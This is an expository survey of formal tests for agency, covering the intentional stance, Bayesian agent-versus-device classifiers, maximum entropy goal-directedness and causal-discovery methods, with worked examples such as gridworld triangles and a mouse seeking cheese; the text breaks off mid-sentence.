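# Formal tests for agency and how their verdicts depend on the modeller's variables

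## What the modeller supplies to a test for agency

An agent, in the sense common to biology, philosophy and artificial intelligence, is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. People usually tell agents from other things easily, recognising that a cat is an agent and a planet is not. A formal test for agency is a mathematical procedure meant to make the same distinction from an explicit description of the system. The modeller, meaning whoever applies the test, writes that description, deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which quantities to track and how finely to track them. The verdict may be a probability that the system is an agent or a list of the points at which something makes a decision. Researchers disagree about how much of a verdict comes from the system and how much from the modeller's choices.

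The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, pointed out that one can predict a thermostat's behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at a certain temperature and turns off the boiler once it believes the room has got there. An engineer can predict the same switching from the rule that the heat is on whenever the temperature is below the setting. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the thermostat as a borderline case between agent and device because the rule and the goal are about equally simple to state, so simplicity gives a modeller little reason to prefer one to the other.

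### The physical and the intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and what acts on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when she foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance expects a thing to do what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set hour. Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores what the thing is made of and treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then expect it to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and formalise the other two. They use "device" for any system that the modeller describes directly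 by its mapping from inputs to outputs, without mentioning a goal.

Orseau and colleagues take three examples from Dennett: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newtonian mechanics gives the path at once. Dennett had a chess computer in mind, but Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, the part of DeepMind's go program that proposes a move from the position on the board. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. Yet the network, used without any search through future moves, only reacts to its input, as the thermostat does, so a purely reactive system can still invite the intentional stance.

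The examples rank systems by how well each stance works on them, but they don't separate agents from non-agents. Almost anything can be given an intentional description. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which could be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the description adds no predictive power. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

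That criterion requires a gain in prediction, but it doesn't specify the rival method to be beaten or how much knowledge and time the predictor has. Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system is an agent is therefore relative to the observer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett looked for a further condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Bennett thought it incredible that physiology would find anything uniting just those behaviours, but the description "it is seeking food" unites them. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, since one mechanical account covers everything it does.

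### What a test must receive before it can run

The modeller first has to draw a boundary around the system being tested. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, which is a large assumption. When Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looked for agents inside small artificial universes, such as grids of cells that all update by the same rule, he found no accepted formal way to pick out the entities in them that might act or perceive. He proposes picking out patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles also have this property, so an entity found this way is not necessarily an agent.

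Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where the modeller draws the system's boundary. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

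The modeller must choose variables inside the boundary and say which are inputs and which are outputs. The mechanism alone may not determine what those variables represent. Dennett observes that the same control mechanism, attached to different sensors and machinery, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The modeller must also choose each variable's possible values. A temperature reading might take two values, cold and warm, or several hundred in tenths of a degree. This choice limits what a hypothesis can express. In the experiments of Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves about a grid, and a device hypothesis may use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell now in front of it: wall, empty, or a balloon in one of four colours. Such a hypothesis therefore cannot describe a triangle that reacts to something two cells ahead.

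What the modeller supplies next depends on the test. For the classifier in *Agents and Devices*, the modeller supplies a class of device hypotheses, a class of goals and a prior weight for each member, and assumes that one class or the other explains the behaviour. The causal test needs interventions, which are ways of altering parts of the system or its surroundings and recording what follows. Kenton and colleagues state that a causal model presupposes a specified procedure for measuring and setting every variable in it. In a Cartesian frame, which is a formal division of the world into an agent and an environment, a list of the agent's options replaces both the classifier's inputs and the interventions.

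Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that informal judgements of agency rest on similar commitments. Whoever makes the judgement must choose a boundary for the system and a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its own action. They also need a principle for distinguishing meaningful pursuit of a goal from the trivial kind that can be attributed to a lectern. Finally, they must decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, because a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive by one standard and rigid by another. Abel and colleagues call these choices, taken together, a reference frame.

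### Refinement, coarsening and predictive power

A refinement is a more detailed description of the same situation. The modeller adds variables, or separates values or possible worlds that the earlier description treated as one. In an example from *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a description has one world in which Amy has a sandwich for lunch. A finer description separates the world where she eats it in red socks from the world where she eats it in yellow socks.

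Coarsening does the reverse, by dropping variables or merging values that the earlier description kept apart. If all that matters about a snack is how much somebody enjoys it, and she enjoys apples and oranges equally, the two merge into one value. Formally, a coarsening is a function from fine worlds to coarse ones in which every coarse world has at least one fine world mapped to it. The function goes only from fine to coarse, since a coarse description such as "a sandwich" does not determine the socks.

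Predictive power is how well the modeller can forecast the system's outputs with the hypotheses and computation available. An engineer who knows a thermostat's wiring can forecast its switching without attributing beliefs and desires to it, while a householder may find it useful to attribute them. Predictive power can change while the variables stay fixed, for instance when the modeller gets a faster computer. Refining the variables need not improve prediction, since adding a variable for Amy's socks may not help the modeller predict her lunch.

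### Mixtures, causal models and decision matrices

Suppose the modeller has several hypotheses about how a system produces its outputs, each of which assigns a probability to whatever the system does. A mixture is the weighted average of those probabilities:

M(y | x) = Σ w(d) × d(y | x)

In this formula, x is the record of inputs, y is the record of outputs, and d(y | x) is the probability that hypothesis d assigns to those outputs. The weights w(d) are prior probabilities that sum to one. Bayes' rule then updates each weight according to how well its hypothesis predicted the outputs. The new weight of d is w(d) × d(y | x) / M(y | x).

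For example, a modeller might give equal weight to two hypotheses about a switch in a cold room. One gives the switch a 90 per cent chance of being on at each reading, and the other gives it 50 per cent. If the switch is on at the first three readings, the hypotheses assign this record probabilities of 0.729 and 0.125, the mixture assigns it 0.427, and the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to about 0.85. A mixture always assigns a record at least w(d) times the probability that its member d assigns, where w(d) is the initial weight of d. Given enough data, the mixture can therefore predict well if the class contains one good hypothesis. A hypothesis that the modeller left out has weight zero, and no evidence can raise it.

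A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that sets its value from other variables and unobserved noise. Its graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second's equation depends on the first. For a thermostat in winter, let R be the reading, S the switch and T the room's temperature an hour later. The switch is on exactly when the reading is cold. The room ends up warm exactly when the switch is on and the boiler works, which it does nine times in ten. The graph is R → S → T.

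An intervention replaces one of the equations. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant. For example, do(S = on) keeps the switch on whatever the reading. Unlike someone who sees the switch on, someone who forced it on can't infer that the reading was cold. A soft intervention replaces the old function with a different one, as when an engineer swaps the boiler for a cooler, so that the switch now cools the room.

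To marginalise out a variable is to drop it while keeping the probabilities of the others, which the modeller does by summing over its possible values. Without the switch, the thermostat model becomes

P(T | R) = Σ P(S | R) × P(T | S), summed over S = on and S = off,

and the graph shrinks to R → T. Forecasts of the room's temperature stay exactly as they were, with a cold reading still followed by a warm room nine times in ten. But the graph no longer contains anything that a modeller could label as the thermostat's action.

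A decision matrix gives the outcome for each combination of an agent's option and a state of its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues use one to describe a person who can choose whether to ask for chocolate but does not control what is in stock.

| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
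| Do not ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Now coarsen the outcomes to levels of enjoyment, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The first two columns become identical, and so do the last two. Once the modeller deletes the duplicates, the environment has two states instead of four:

| | Only fruit | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Do not ask | 2 | 2 |

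The person still has two distinct options, but the matrix no longer records which fruit she gets.

### What the tests return

The classifier of Orseau and colleagues compares a mixture of devices with a mixture of goal-pursuing agents and returns the probability that the system is an agent. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues returns a graph that marks some variables as decisions and others as the objectives those decisions serve. The theory of Cartesian frames starts with a given division between agent and environment and lists what that agent controls and observes.

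Formal tests for agency give different kinds of answer, and changing the description affects each kind differently. A probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The label "decision" is either present or absent, and it disappears if the modeller removes the variable it is attached to. The list for a Cartesian frame may get longer or shorter, but the agent remains because the modeller specified it.

Much of the argument about these tests is over whether a verdict holds when the modeller refines the variables, and which verdict to believe if it changes. The modeller might, for example, split the thermostat's reading into tenths of a degree or add a variable for the boiler's fuel. A separate difficulty is that Dennett's criterion and the Bayesian classifier both favour descriptions that predict well. A modeller who could compute a stockbroker's movements from physics alone might have no use for the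 stockbroker's goals, though Dennett denies that this would make the goals any less real.

If verdicts shift with the modeller's choices, it matters whether some boundary and set of variables are the right ones. Abel and colleagues hold that the commitments behind a judgement of agency are arbitrary. Dennett agrees that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but he considers its success or failure with a given system a perfectly objective fact.

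## Agency as the better prediction: agents and devices

Dennett refused to count a lectern as a believer because attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour. This suggests that a system is an agent to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better by assuming it has goals than by assuming it has only reflexes. A reflex here is a fixed reaction to the input the system has just received, and perhaps to a little of what came before.

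The best argument for this view is that a goal applies to every situation, including new ones, while a table of an animal's reflexes covers only situations in which someone has watched the animal. If we know that a mouse wants the cheese and knows its way around, we can forecast its turns in a maze where we have never seen it run. The table would need a new entry for each corner of that maze. If the forecasts keep coming true, the goal describes something about the mouse that the table leaves out.

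The view doesn't require an agent to be perfectly rational. A mouse that sometimes takes a wrong turn is still easier to predict from its liking for cheese than from a list of its turns. Because the view relies only on behaviour, a modeller can apply it to an animal or machine whose inner workings nobody understands.

### The two mixtures

Orseau and colleagues turn this view into a calculation. The modeller records a system's inputs and outputs at each step, then works out how probable those outputs would be if the system were a device and how probable if it were an agent.

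The device mixture, D(y | x), is the average of the device hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their prior probabilities.

An agent hypothesis takes more work, because a goal doesn't by itself assign probabilities to actions. The modeller starts with a utility function u, which says how good each outcome is, and a model of the environment. Planning then gives each available action a value, which is the total utility the agent can expect after taking it, with later utility counting for less. Orseau and colleagues suppose that the agent takes one of the highest-value actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, its error rate. Actions that tie for the highest value share the 1 − ε equally, and the remaining actions share the ε equally.

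Reinforcement learning is the task of finding actions that serve a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way, from observed actions to the reward they seem to serve. The agent mixture does this with many goals and error rates at once. Since the modeller doesn't know the error rate, Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and the average has a simple form. Suppose a system makes T moves, each time with four moves available and a single best one, and picks the best move k times. The probability of its moves, given the goal u, is then

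P(y | x, u) = (1/3)^(T − k) / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. For a system that picks the best move nine times in ten, this comes to 1/330. Giving every move a probability of one quarter would assign the same ten moves about one chance in a million, so the goal predicts them some 3,000 times better than guessing does. The agent mixture is the weighted average over goals:

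G(y | x) = Σ w(u) × P(y | x, u).

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | x, y) = G(y | x) / (G(y | x) + D(y | x)).

### The triangle and the balloons

In the experiments, the triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons in fixed places. Each balloon is a possible goal, and the four goals have equal weights. Reaching the goal balloon earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle plans over the whole map using its row and column.

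The device hypotheses use much less information, only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 contexts. A deterministic device has one fixed move for each context, so there are 4^24 such devices, about 280 trillion. The mixture handles these, along with less reliable devices, by counting past moves. If the triangle has been in a context n times before and made a certain move on m of those visits, the mixture gives that move a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 4). If the triangle always makes the same move in a context, the mixture gives that move a probability of 1/4 on the first visit, 2/5 on the second and 3/6 on the third.

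Orseau and colleagues report each result as a negative log-likelihood, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the whole path. Lower numbers mean better prediction. Raising e (about 2.718) to the difference between a pair of results gives the odds. For the run straight to the magenta balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent, a probability of 0.999. The last column below gives the odds calculated this way.

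| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

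The paper's posterior figures appear not to match these likelihood differences in two cases. It seems to list 17.24 for wall-following, where the likelihoods imply 25.46, and 19.40 for circling, where they imply 19.47. The verdict in both cases is "device" with either figure.

These verdicts match what most people would say about the paths, but the experimenters chose the triangle's moves. The results therefore show that the classifier sorts recognisable patterns as intended, but can't show that it detects goals in a system whose nature is in doubt. Orseau and colleagues say a comparison with human judgements would be informative.

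The equal prior also matters, at least for short paths. A modeller who started out believing that one triangle in a thousand pursues a goal would end up at roughly even odds after watching the direct run.

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it produced stronger odds for agency than the direct run. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. A longer path also gives more evidence, because evidence accumulates with each step. So the probability measures how sure the modeller should be that the system is an agent, not how much of an agent it is.

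Both mixtures predict the random path worse than assigning each move a probability of one quarter, which would score 138.63 over 100 steps. The classifier still returns "device" with a probability of 0.92, because it can only answer "agent" or "device" and the device mixture scores slightly better.

The wall-following result also needs a qualification, because the list of goals contained only the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues comment that the triangle may seem to want to avoid walls, but that this impression of agency fades once we see that a simple reactive rule explains the path. The rule beat the hypothesis that the triangle wanted a balloon, but it was never compared with the hypothesis that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

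### A change of goal

In the remaining experiment, the triangle seems to head for the magenta balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49 on this path. If the modeller assumes the triangle had a single goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.14, because a long stretch of the path leads away from whichever balloon the modeller picks as the goal. The odds are then about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device.

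But people often change their minds halfway, as the psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had pointed out in work on how we infer other people's goals. Orseau and colleagues therefore built a second agent mixture in which goals may change. After step t, the triangle keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and may take up another with probability 1/(t + 1), so changes are likely at the start and become rarer. This method did not combine well with averaging over all error rates, so they used 50 fixed rates instead.

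The new agent mixture scores 30.30 on the same path, which puts the odds at about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent. The grid, the device hypotheses and the equal prior are also unchanged. The only change is a longer list of things an agent might do, and it moves the verdict from near certainty of a device to near certainty of an agent.

If the triangle never changes its goal, allowing for changes worsens the agent mixture's score by at most the logarithm of t + 1, which is 4.6 after 100 steps. On this path, allowing for them improved the score by almost 62. A modeller who expects goals to change now and then therefore has good reason to use the second mixture. A modeller without that expectation would find nothing in the posterior formula that suggests trying it. With the first mixture, the formula gives "device" a very high probability, and nothing in that result shows that a much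 better hypothesis has been left out.

The comparison also wasn't even-handed, because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals but didn't let devices switch from one table of reflexes to another, as a heating controller does when it has separate programmes for day and night. A device mixture with that freedom might have scored better than 64.49. The reversal shows that a verdict can depend strongly on which hypotheses the modeller admits, even before the modeller changes the variables, for instance by letting the device hypotheses use the triangle's position.

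### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues object that a goal adds nothing to the explanation of very simple behaviour. They understand the classifier as a test of how much a goal compresses the description of what a system does. Suppose a machine turns left or right only once, and it turns left. "It turns left" is as short a description as "it wants what is on the left". If the modeller gives left and right equal weight among both devices and goals, each mixture assigns the turn a probability of one half, and the verdict stays at 0.5. Yet the machine may be one that would have turned right if what it wanted had been there.

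They also object that the classifier uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may mistake an accident for a purpose. Their example is a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident, since it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

A defender of the relative definition has a good answer about the rock. Being optimal for some goal isn't enough to make it an agent, because the goal must also predict its behaviour better than a device description does, and "it stays where it is" already predicts the rock perfectly. An accident could produce a false verdict only through many different moves that all happened to serve one goal and that no short list of reflexes could match. If a system picks at random among four moves, the chance that it makes the single best move for a given goal twenty times in a row is about one in a trillion.

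The objection about simple behaviour is harder to answer. Watching the machine many times with the prize in different places would soon rule out "it turns left", but not "it turns towards the prize", which is also a reflex and predicts as well as the goal does. The defender has to accept a tie here, as Orseau and colleagues do for the thermostat. On a relative definition, a tie is a reasonable report of what the observer knows.

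The disagreement is about what the word "agent" should describe. If it describes the best available account of a system's recorded behaviour, two systems with the same record should get the same verdict. Kenton and colleagues want it to describe a capacity to adapt, which a system may have even if the record never shows it.

### When the modeller may attribute any goal

The classifier compared four hand-picked goals with the devices. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers a modeller who may attribute any goal and any beliefs. This modeller also knows the system's policy rather than just one recorded path. The policy fixes how likely each output is after every possible sequence of inputs.

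To describe the system as an agent, the modeller supplies an imagined environment, which McGregor and his co-authors call a teleo-environment. It receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system can't observe. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once. If the policy gives success the highest possible probability, the modeller can, without contradiction, treat the system as if it believed itself to be in that environment and wanted that success. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, so a system with wildly false beliefs can still count as rational. The agent hypotheses in the gridworld didn't allow for false beliefs about the environment, because they described agents that planned with the true map.

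With this much freedom, every system passes, because any policy is optimal in an imagined environment where success never comes. That attribution is trivial and can't be used to predict anything. A stricter test requires the system's policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the policies meeting this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which involve no chance. For any deterministic policy, there is an imagined environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible, much as in Dennett's story about the lectern. A policy that involves chance can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do just as well. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the formal treatment.

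McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite the classifier as an approach that has to deal with it. Being optimal for some goal doesn't give deterministic systems any recognisable pattern of behaviour. The theorem doesn't refute the classifier, which never considers all possible goals on equal terms. Orseau and colleagues use a short list of goals or, for longer lists, universal and speed priors that give less weight to complicated or slow hypotheses. But a modeller who admitted every teleo-environment could match any deterministic device with an agent that predicts it equally well, so only the prior weights would distinguish the two.

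They also show that a system can behave as if its beliefs differed from an outside observer's. Suppose a system's first step either succeeds and leads to situation X, with probability 0.9, or fails and leads to situation Y. The system can't tell which has happened. In X, action A would bring a second success. In Y, action B would bring a first one. A second success adds nothing, so the system should choose B, which guarantees at least one success, while A leaves the chance at 0.9. An outside observer would put the probability of X at 0.9, but a system that always chooses B behaves as if it were sure of being in Y.

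McGregor and colleagues call the matching rule for updating attributed beliefs value-laden filtering. The modeller applies Bayes' rule to both what the system has sensed and the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. They prove that an attribution consistent with the system's behaviour at one step, when updated this way, is consistent with it at the next. The modeller can instead rewrite the imagined environment so that success occurs at most once, and ordinary Bayesian updating then works, so the same behaviour supports different accounts of what the system believes.

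Value-laden filtering can fail when the system has limited memory. In one puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, so he does best by choosing at random. McGregor and colleagues show that, for their version of the puzzle, no attribution to the driver updates by value-laden filtering.

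They acknowledge a larger gap, which is that their framework determines which attributions are consistent but not which are better. It therefore doesn't capture Dennett's main point, that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on memory and thinking will provide a standard for judging which attributions are better.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

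*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how well a goal predicts what a system does, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares predictions based on goals with chance, whereas the classifier compares them with predictions based on reflexes.

Their example is a mouse with a block of cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The modeller builds a causal model with three variables: the position of the cheese, the mouse's move (the supposed decision), and whether the mouse gets the cheese (the supposed target). The utility is +1 with the cheese and −1 without it.

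A mouse can want cheese without being good at getting it. So for every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random one that achieves it. The point of choosing the most random policy is to assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. When there is one decision, these policies have the form

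q(a | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | a, s]).

Here a is the action, s is what the agent observes, and E[U | a, s] is the agent's expected utility. The number β sets how strongly utility influences the choice. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably. The more utility a mistake would lose, the less likely the agent is to make it, whereas in the classifier an agent that errs is as likely to choose a much worse action as a slightly worse one.

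The score of a system is then

MEG = max over q of E[log q(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and the expectation is over what the system really does. With several decisions, the terms add up. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

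MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for purely random behaviour and for any target the decision can't affect. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because a β half as large gives the same policy. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, since both are far from random. The modeller can add a minus sign to tell them apart.

MEG compares its prediction with chance, so it rates some systems quite differently from the classifier. If every switch a thermostat makes is the single best one for keeping the room at its setting, the thermostat gets the maximum score, however short the rule that describes it. The accidental-optimality objection is also more serious here, because the score doesn't drop when a reflex fits the behaviour better. The rock in the pipe happens to avoid this problem, because if it can only stay where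 it is, n is 1 and the score is zero.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff along the top row. On three moves in ten, wind carries it one square further up than it intended. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment they scored policies that made increasingly random moves. At error rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, MEG for the environment's own reward was 2.4, 0.20 and 0.008. They also trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted each policy, which raised the scores to 26.1, 2.9 and 0.091. At the lowest error rate, the same behaviour scored about eleven times as high when the modeller didn't fix the goal in advance. As in the triangle example, the score depends heavily on which goals the modeller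 considers.

Another experiment widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and scored the optimal policy each time. For the true reward, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues say the scores fell because an easier goal leaves more ways to succeed without trying, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit that trend. When the network searched for the utility function, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like one pursuing a narrower goal.

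With the one-square goal, the network reached 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. If the network can represent the true reward, a search that found the best utility function would score at least as high. But the algorithm can settle on a worse function, and MacDermott and colleagues describe its result as a lower bound.

The modeller can also name one or more target variables and allow every utility function over them. The result then depends heavily on the choice of targets. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, for much the same reason that McGregor and colleagues could make any deterministic policy uniquely optimal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave actions out of the targets, and they note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

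Moving the target closer to the decision never lowers the score, provided the new target carries all of the decision's influence on the old one. An agent directed towards next week's outcome is therefore at least as directed towards tomorrow's. A system may also score low because it is pursuing something the modeller didn't think to measure. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and that a system may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them.

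*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that their definition has conceptual and technical problems and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. If so, MEG can't reveal a property that a system has independently of any modeller. This is less of a problem for Orseau and colleagues, who offered a subjective probability from the start.

MacDermott and colleagues point out a further weakness of MEG: it can give very different scores to two almost identical policies. The score averages only over the situations a system actually meets, so policies that differ only in their first move can score differently if that move takes them to different parts of a grid. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one part may fail in another, because the system was pursuing something else that happened to coincide with that goal in the first part. MacDermott and colleagues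 suggest that a modeller might separate real goals from such coincidences by intervening on the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, and checking which goal still predicts the behaviour.

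## Agency as adaptation: mechanised causal graphs

An experimenter can test whether a system acts for the sake of some outcome by changing how its actions affect that outcome and seeing whether it starts to act differently. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on this test. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, the set of rules by which it chooses its actions, if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

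The best argument for this definition is that if a system does something because of its consequences, what it does should depend on those consequences. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, describe a Mr Jones who turns on his sprinkler because water makes his grass green. If someone replaced his lawn with a grass that needs less water, he would water it less. A timer set to the same schedule would have made the first lawn just as green, but it would go on watering the second one as before. We can therefore tell Mr Jones from the timer by replacing the grass, but not from a record of the watering before then.

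The experiment also helps with the machine that turns left once, a case the Bayesian classifier could not settle. An experimenter can move the prize to the right, let the machine find out, and see whether it still turns left.

The definition also distinguishes what a system aims at from what it merely affects. A lorry driver's choice of route affects how much noise reaches the houses on it. The driver would take the same route even knowing that the householders had fitted double glazing, so the driver isn't trying to influence the noise. The modeller doesn't have to say in advance who is making decisions or what they want, because the experiments are supposed to reveal both.

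### Mechanisms as variables

An ordinary structural causal model cannot represent adaptation, in which a change to one equation leads some system to change another. Kenton and colleagues therefore use a mechanised model, in which every object-level variable has its own mechanism variable. In Mr Jones's garden, the object-level variables are whether he waters the grass and how green it gets. The mechanism for the grass is how it responds to water, and the mechanism for the watering is his decision rule. An arrow from the first mechanism to the second means that he would change his watering habits if the grass responded differently to water.

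Causal modellers commonly assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. Countries differ in altitude, for example, but altitude affects temperature by the same physical law in all of them. A decision rule that adapts to other mechanisms breaks this assumption. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods relying on it apply only to data that agents did not help generate, which probably excludes much of sociology.

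The effect of an intervention in a mechanised model depends on whether it happens before or after the agents choose their policies. *Discovering Agents* takes its terms for this distinction from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Agents can take a pre-policy intervention into account when they choose their policies. A post-policy intervention comes too late for that, so they keep their policies even if those no longer make sense. An experimenter makes a pre-policy change by setting a mechanism variable and a post-policy change by setting an object-level variable. Only pre-policy changes can reveal an agent, because after a post-policy change, a system that can adapt its policy looks the same as one that can't.

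Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference by imagining that an animal faces the same situation many times and can revise its decision rule between runs, based only on earlier runs. The experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by changing the situation in every run, waiting until the animal's behaviour settles, and then observing which rule it follows. An intervention on an object-level variable changes something in a single run after the behaviour has settled.

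### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The object-level variables are the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U, and the graph is D → X → U.

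If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. The table shows what happens when the experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Better choice |
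|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to aiming left when the cheese is usually on the left. It should also switch direction when the ice gets so slippery that the mouse mostly slides the opposite way, since it then has to aim away from the cheese to reach it. If both things change at once, the mouse should keep its original direction.

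The last row of the table shows that the size of the change matters. With the cheese on the right only 60 per cent of the time, the mouse succeeds less often, but right is still the better choice. A mouse that always takes the better option would therefore still go right, and an experimenter who made only changes of this size would wrongly conclude that it wasn't an agent.

If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left in only one run, after the mouse has settled on going right, the mouse still goes right and usually misses the cheese. The experimenter can't tell from this whether the mouse is an agent.

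### From experiments to decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a two-stage procedure. The experimenter first finds out which variables respond to which, then uses this pattern to label some as decisions and others as utilities. Below, m(D) stands for the mechanism of D (the mouse's decision rule), m(X) for the slipperiness of the ice, and m(U) for where the cheese tends to be.

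Leave-one-out discovery is the method for finding arrows. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every other variable by intervention, sets W to different values and checks whether the probabilities of V's values change. If they change for at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow from W to V. Because everything else is fixed, W can't be acting on V through a third variable.

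The mouse model has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test, and seven of them get an arrow. Two arrows, D → X and X → U, make up the original graph. Three link each mechanism to the variable it governs. The remaining two are m(X) → m(D) and m(U) → m(D), because the mouse changes its rule when the ice changes and when the cheese moves. There is no arrow from m(D) to m(X), because forcing the mouse to follow a different rule doesn't change how slippery the ice is.

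Kenton has estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as does the number of pairs. But for each pair, the published procedure may also have to go through every combination of values of the other variables, and each variable the modeller adds multiplies the number of combinations.

The arrows alone don't show what the mouse wants, because its decision rule responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. For this, the experimenter looks for terminal edges. An arrow from m(W) to m(V) is a terminal edge if it passes two tests:

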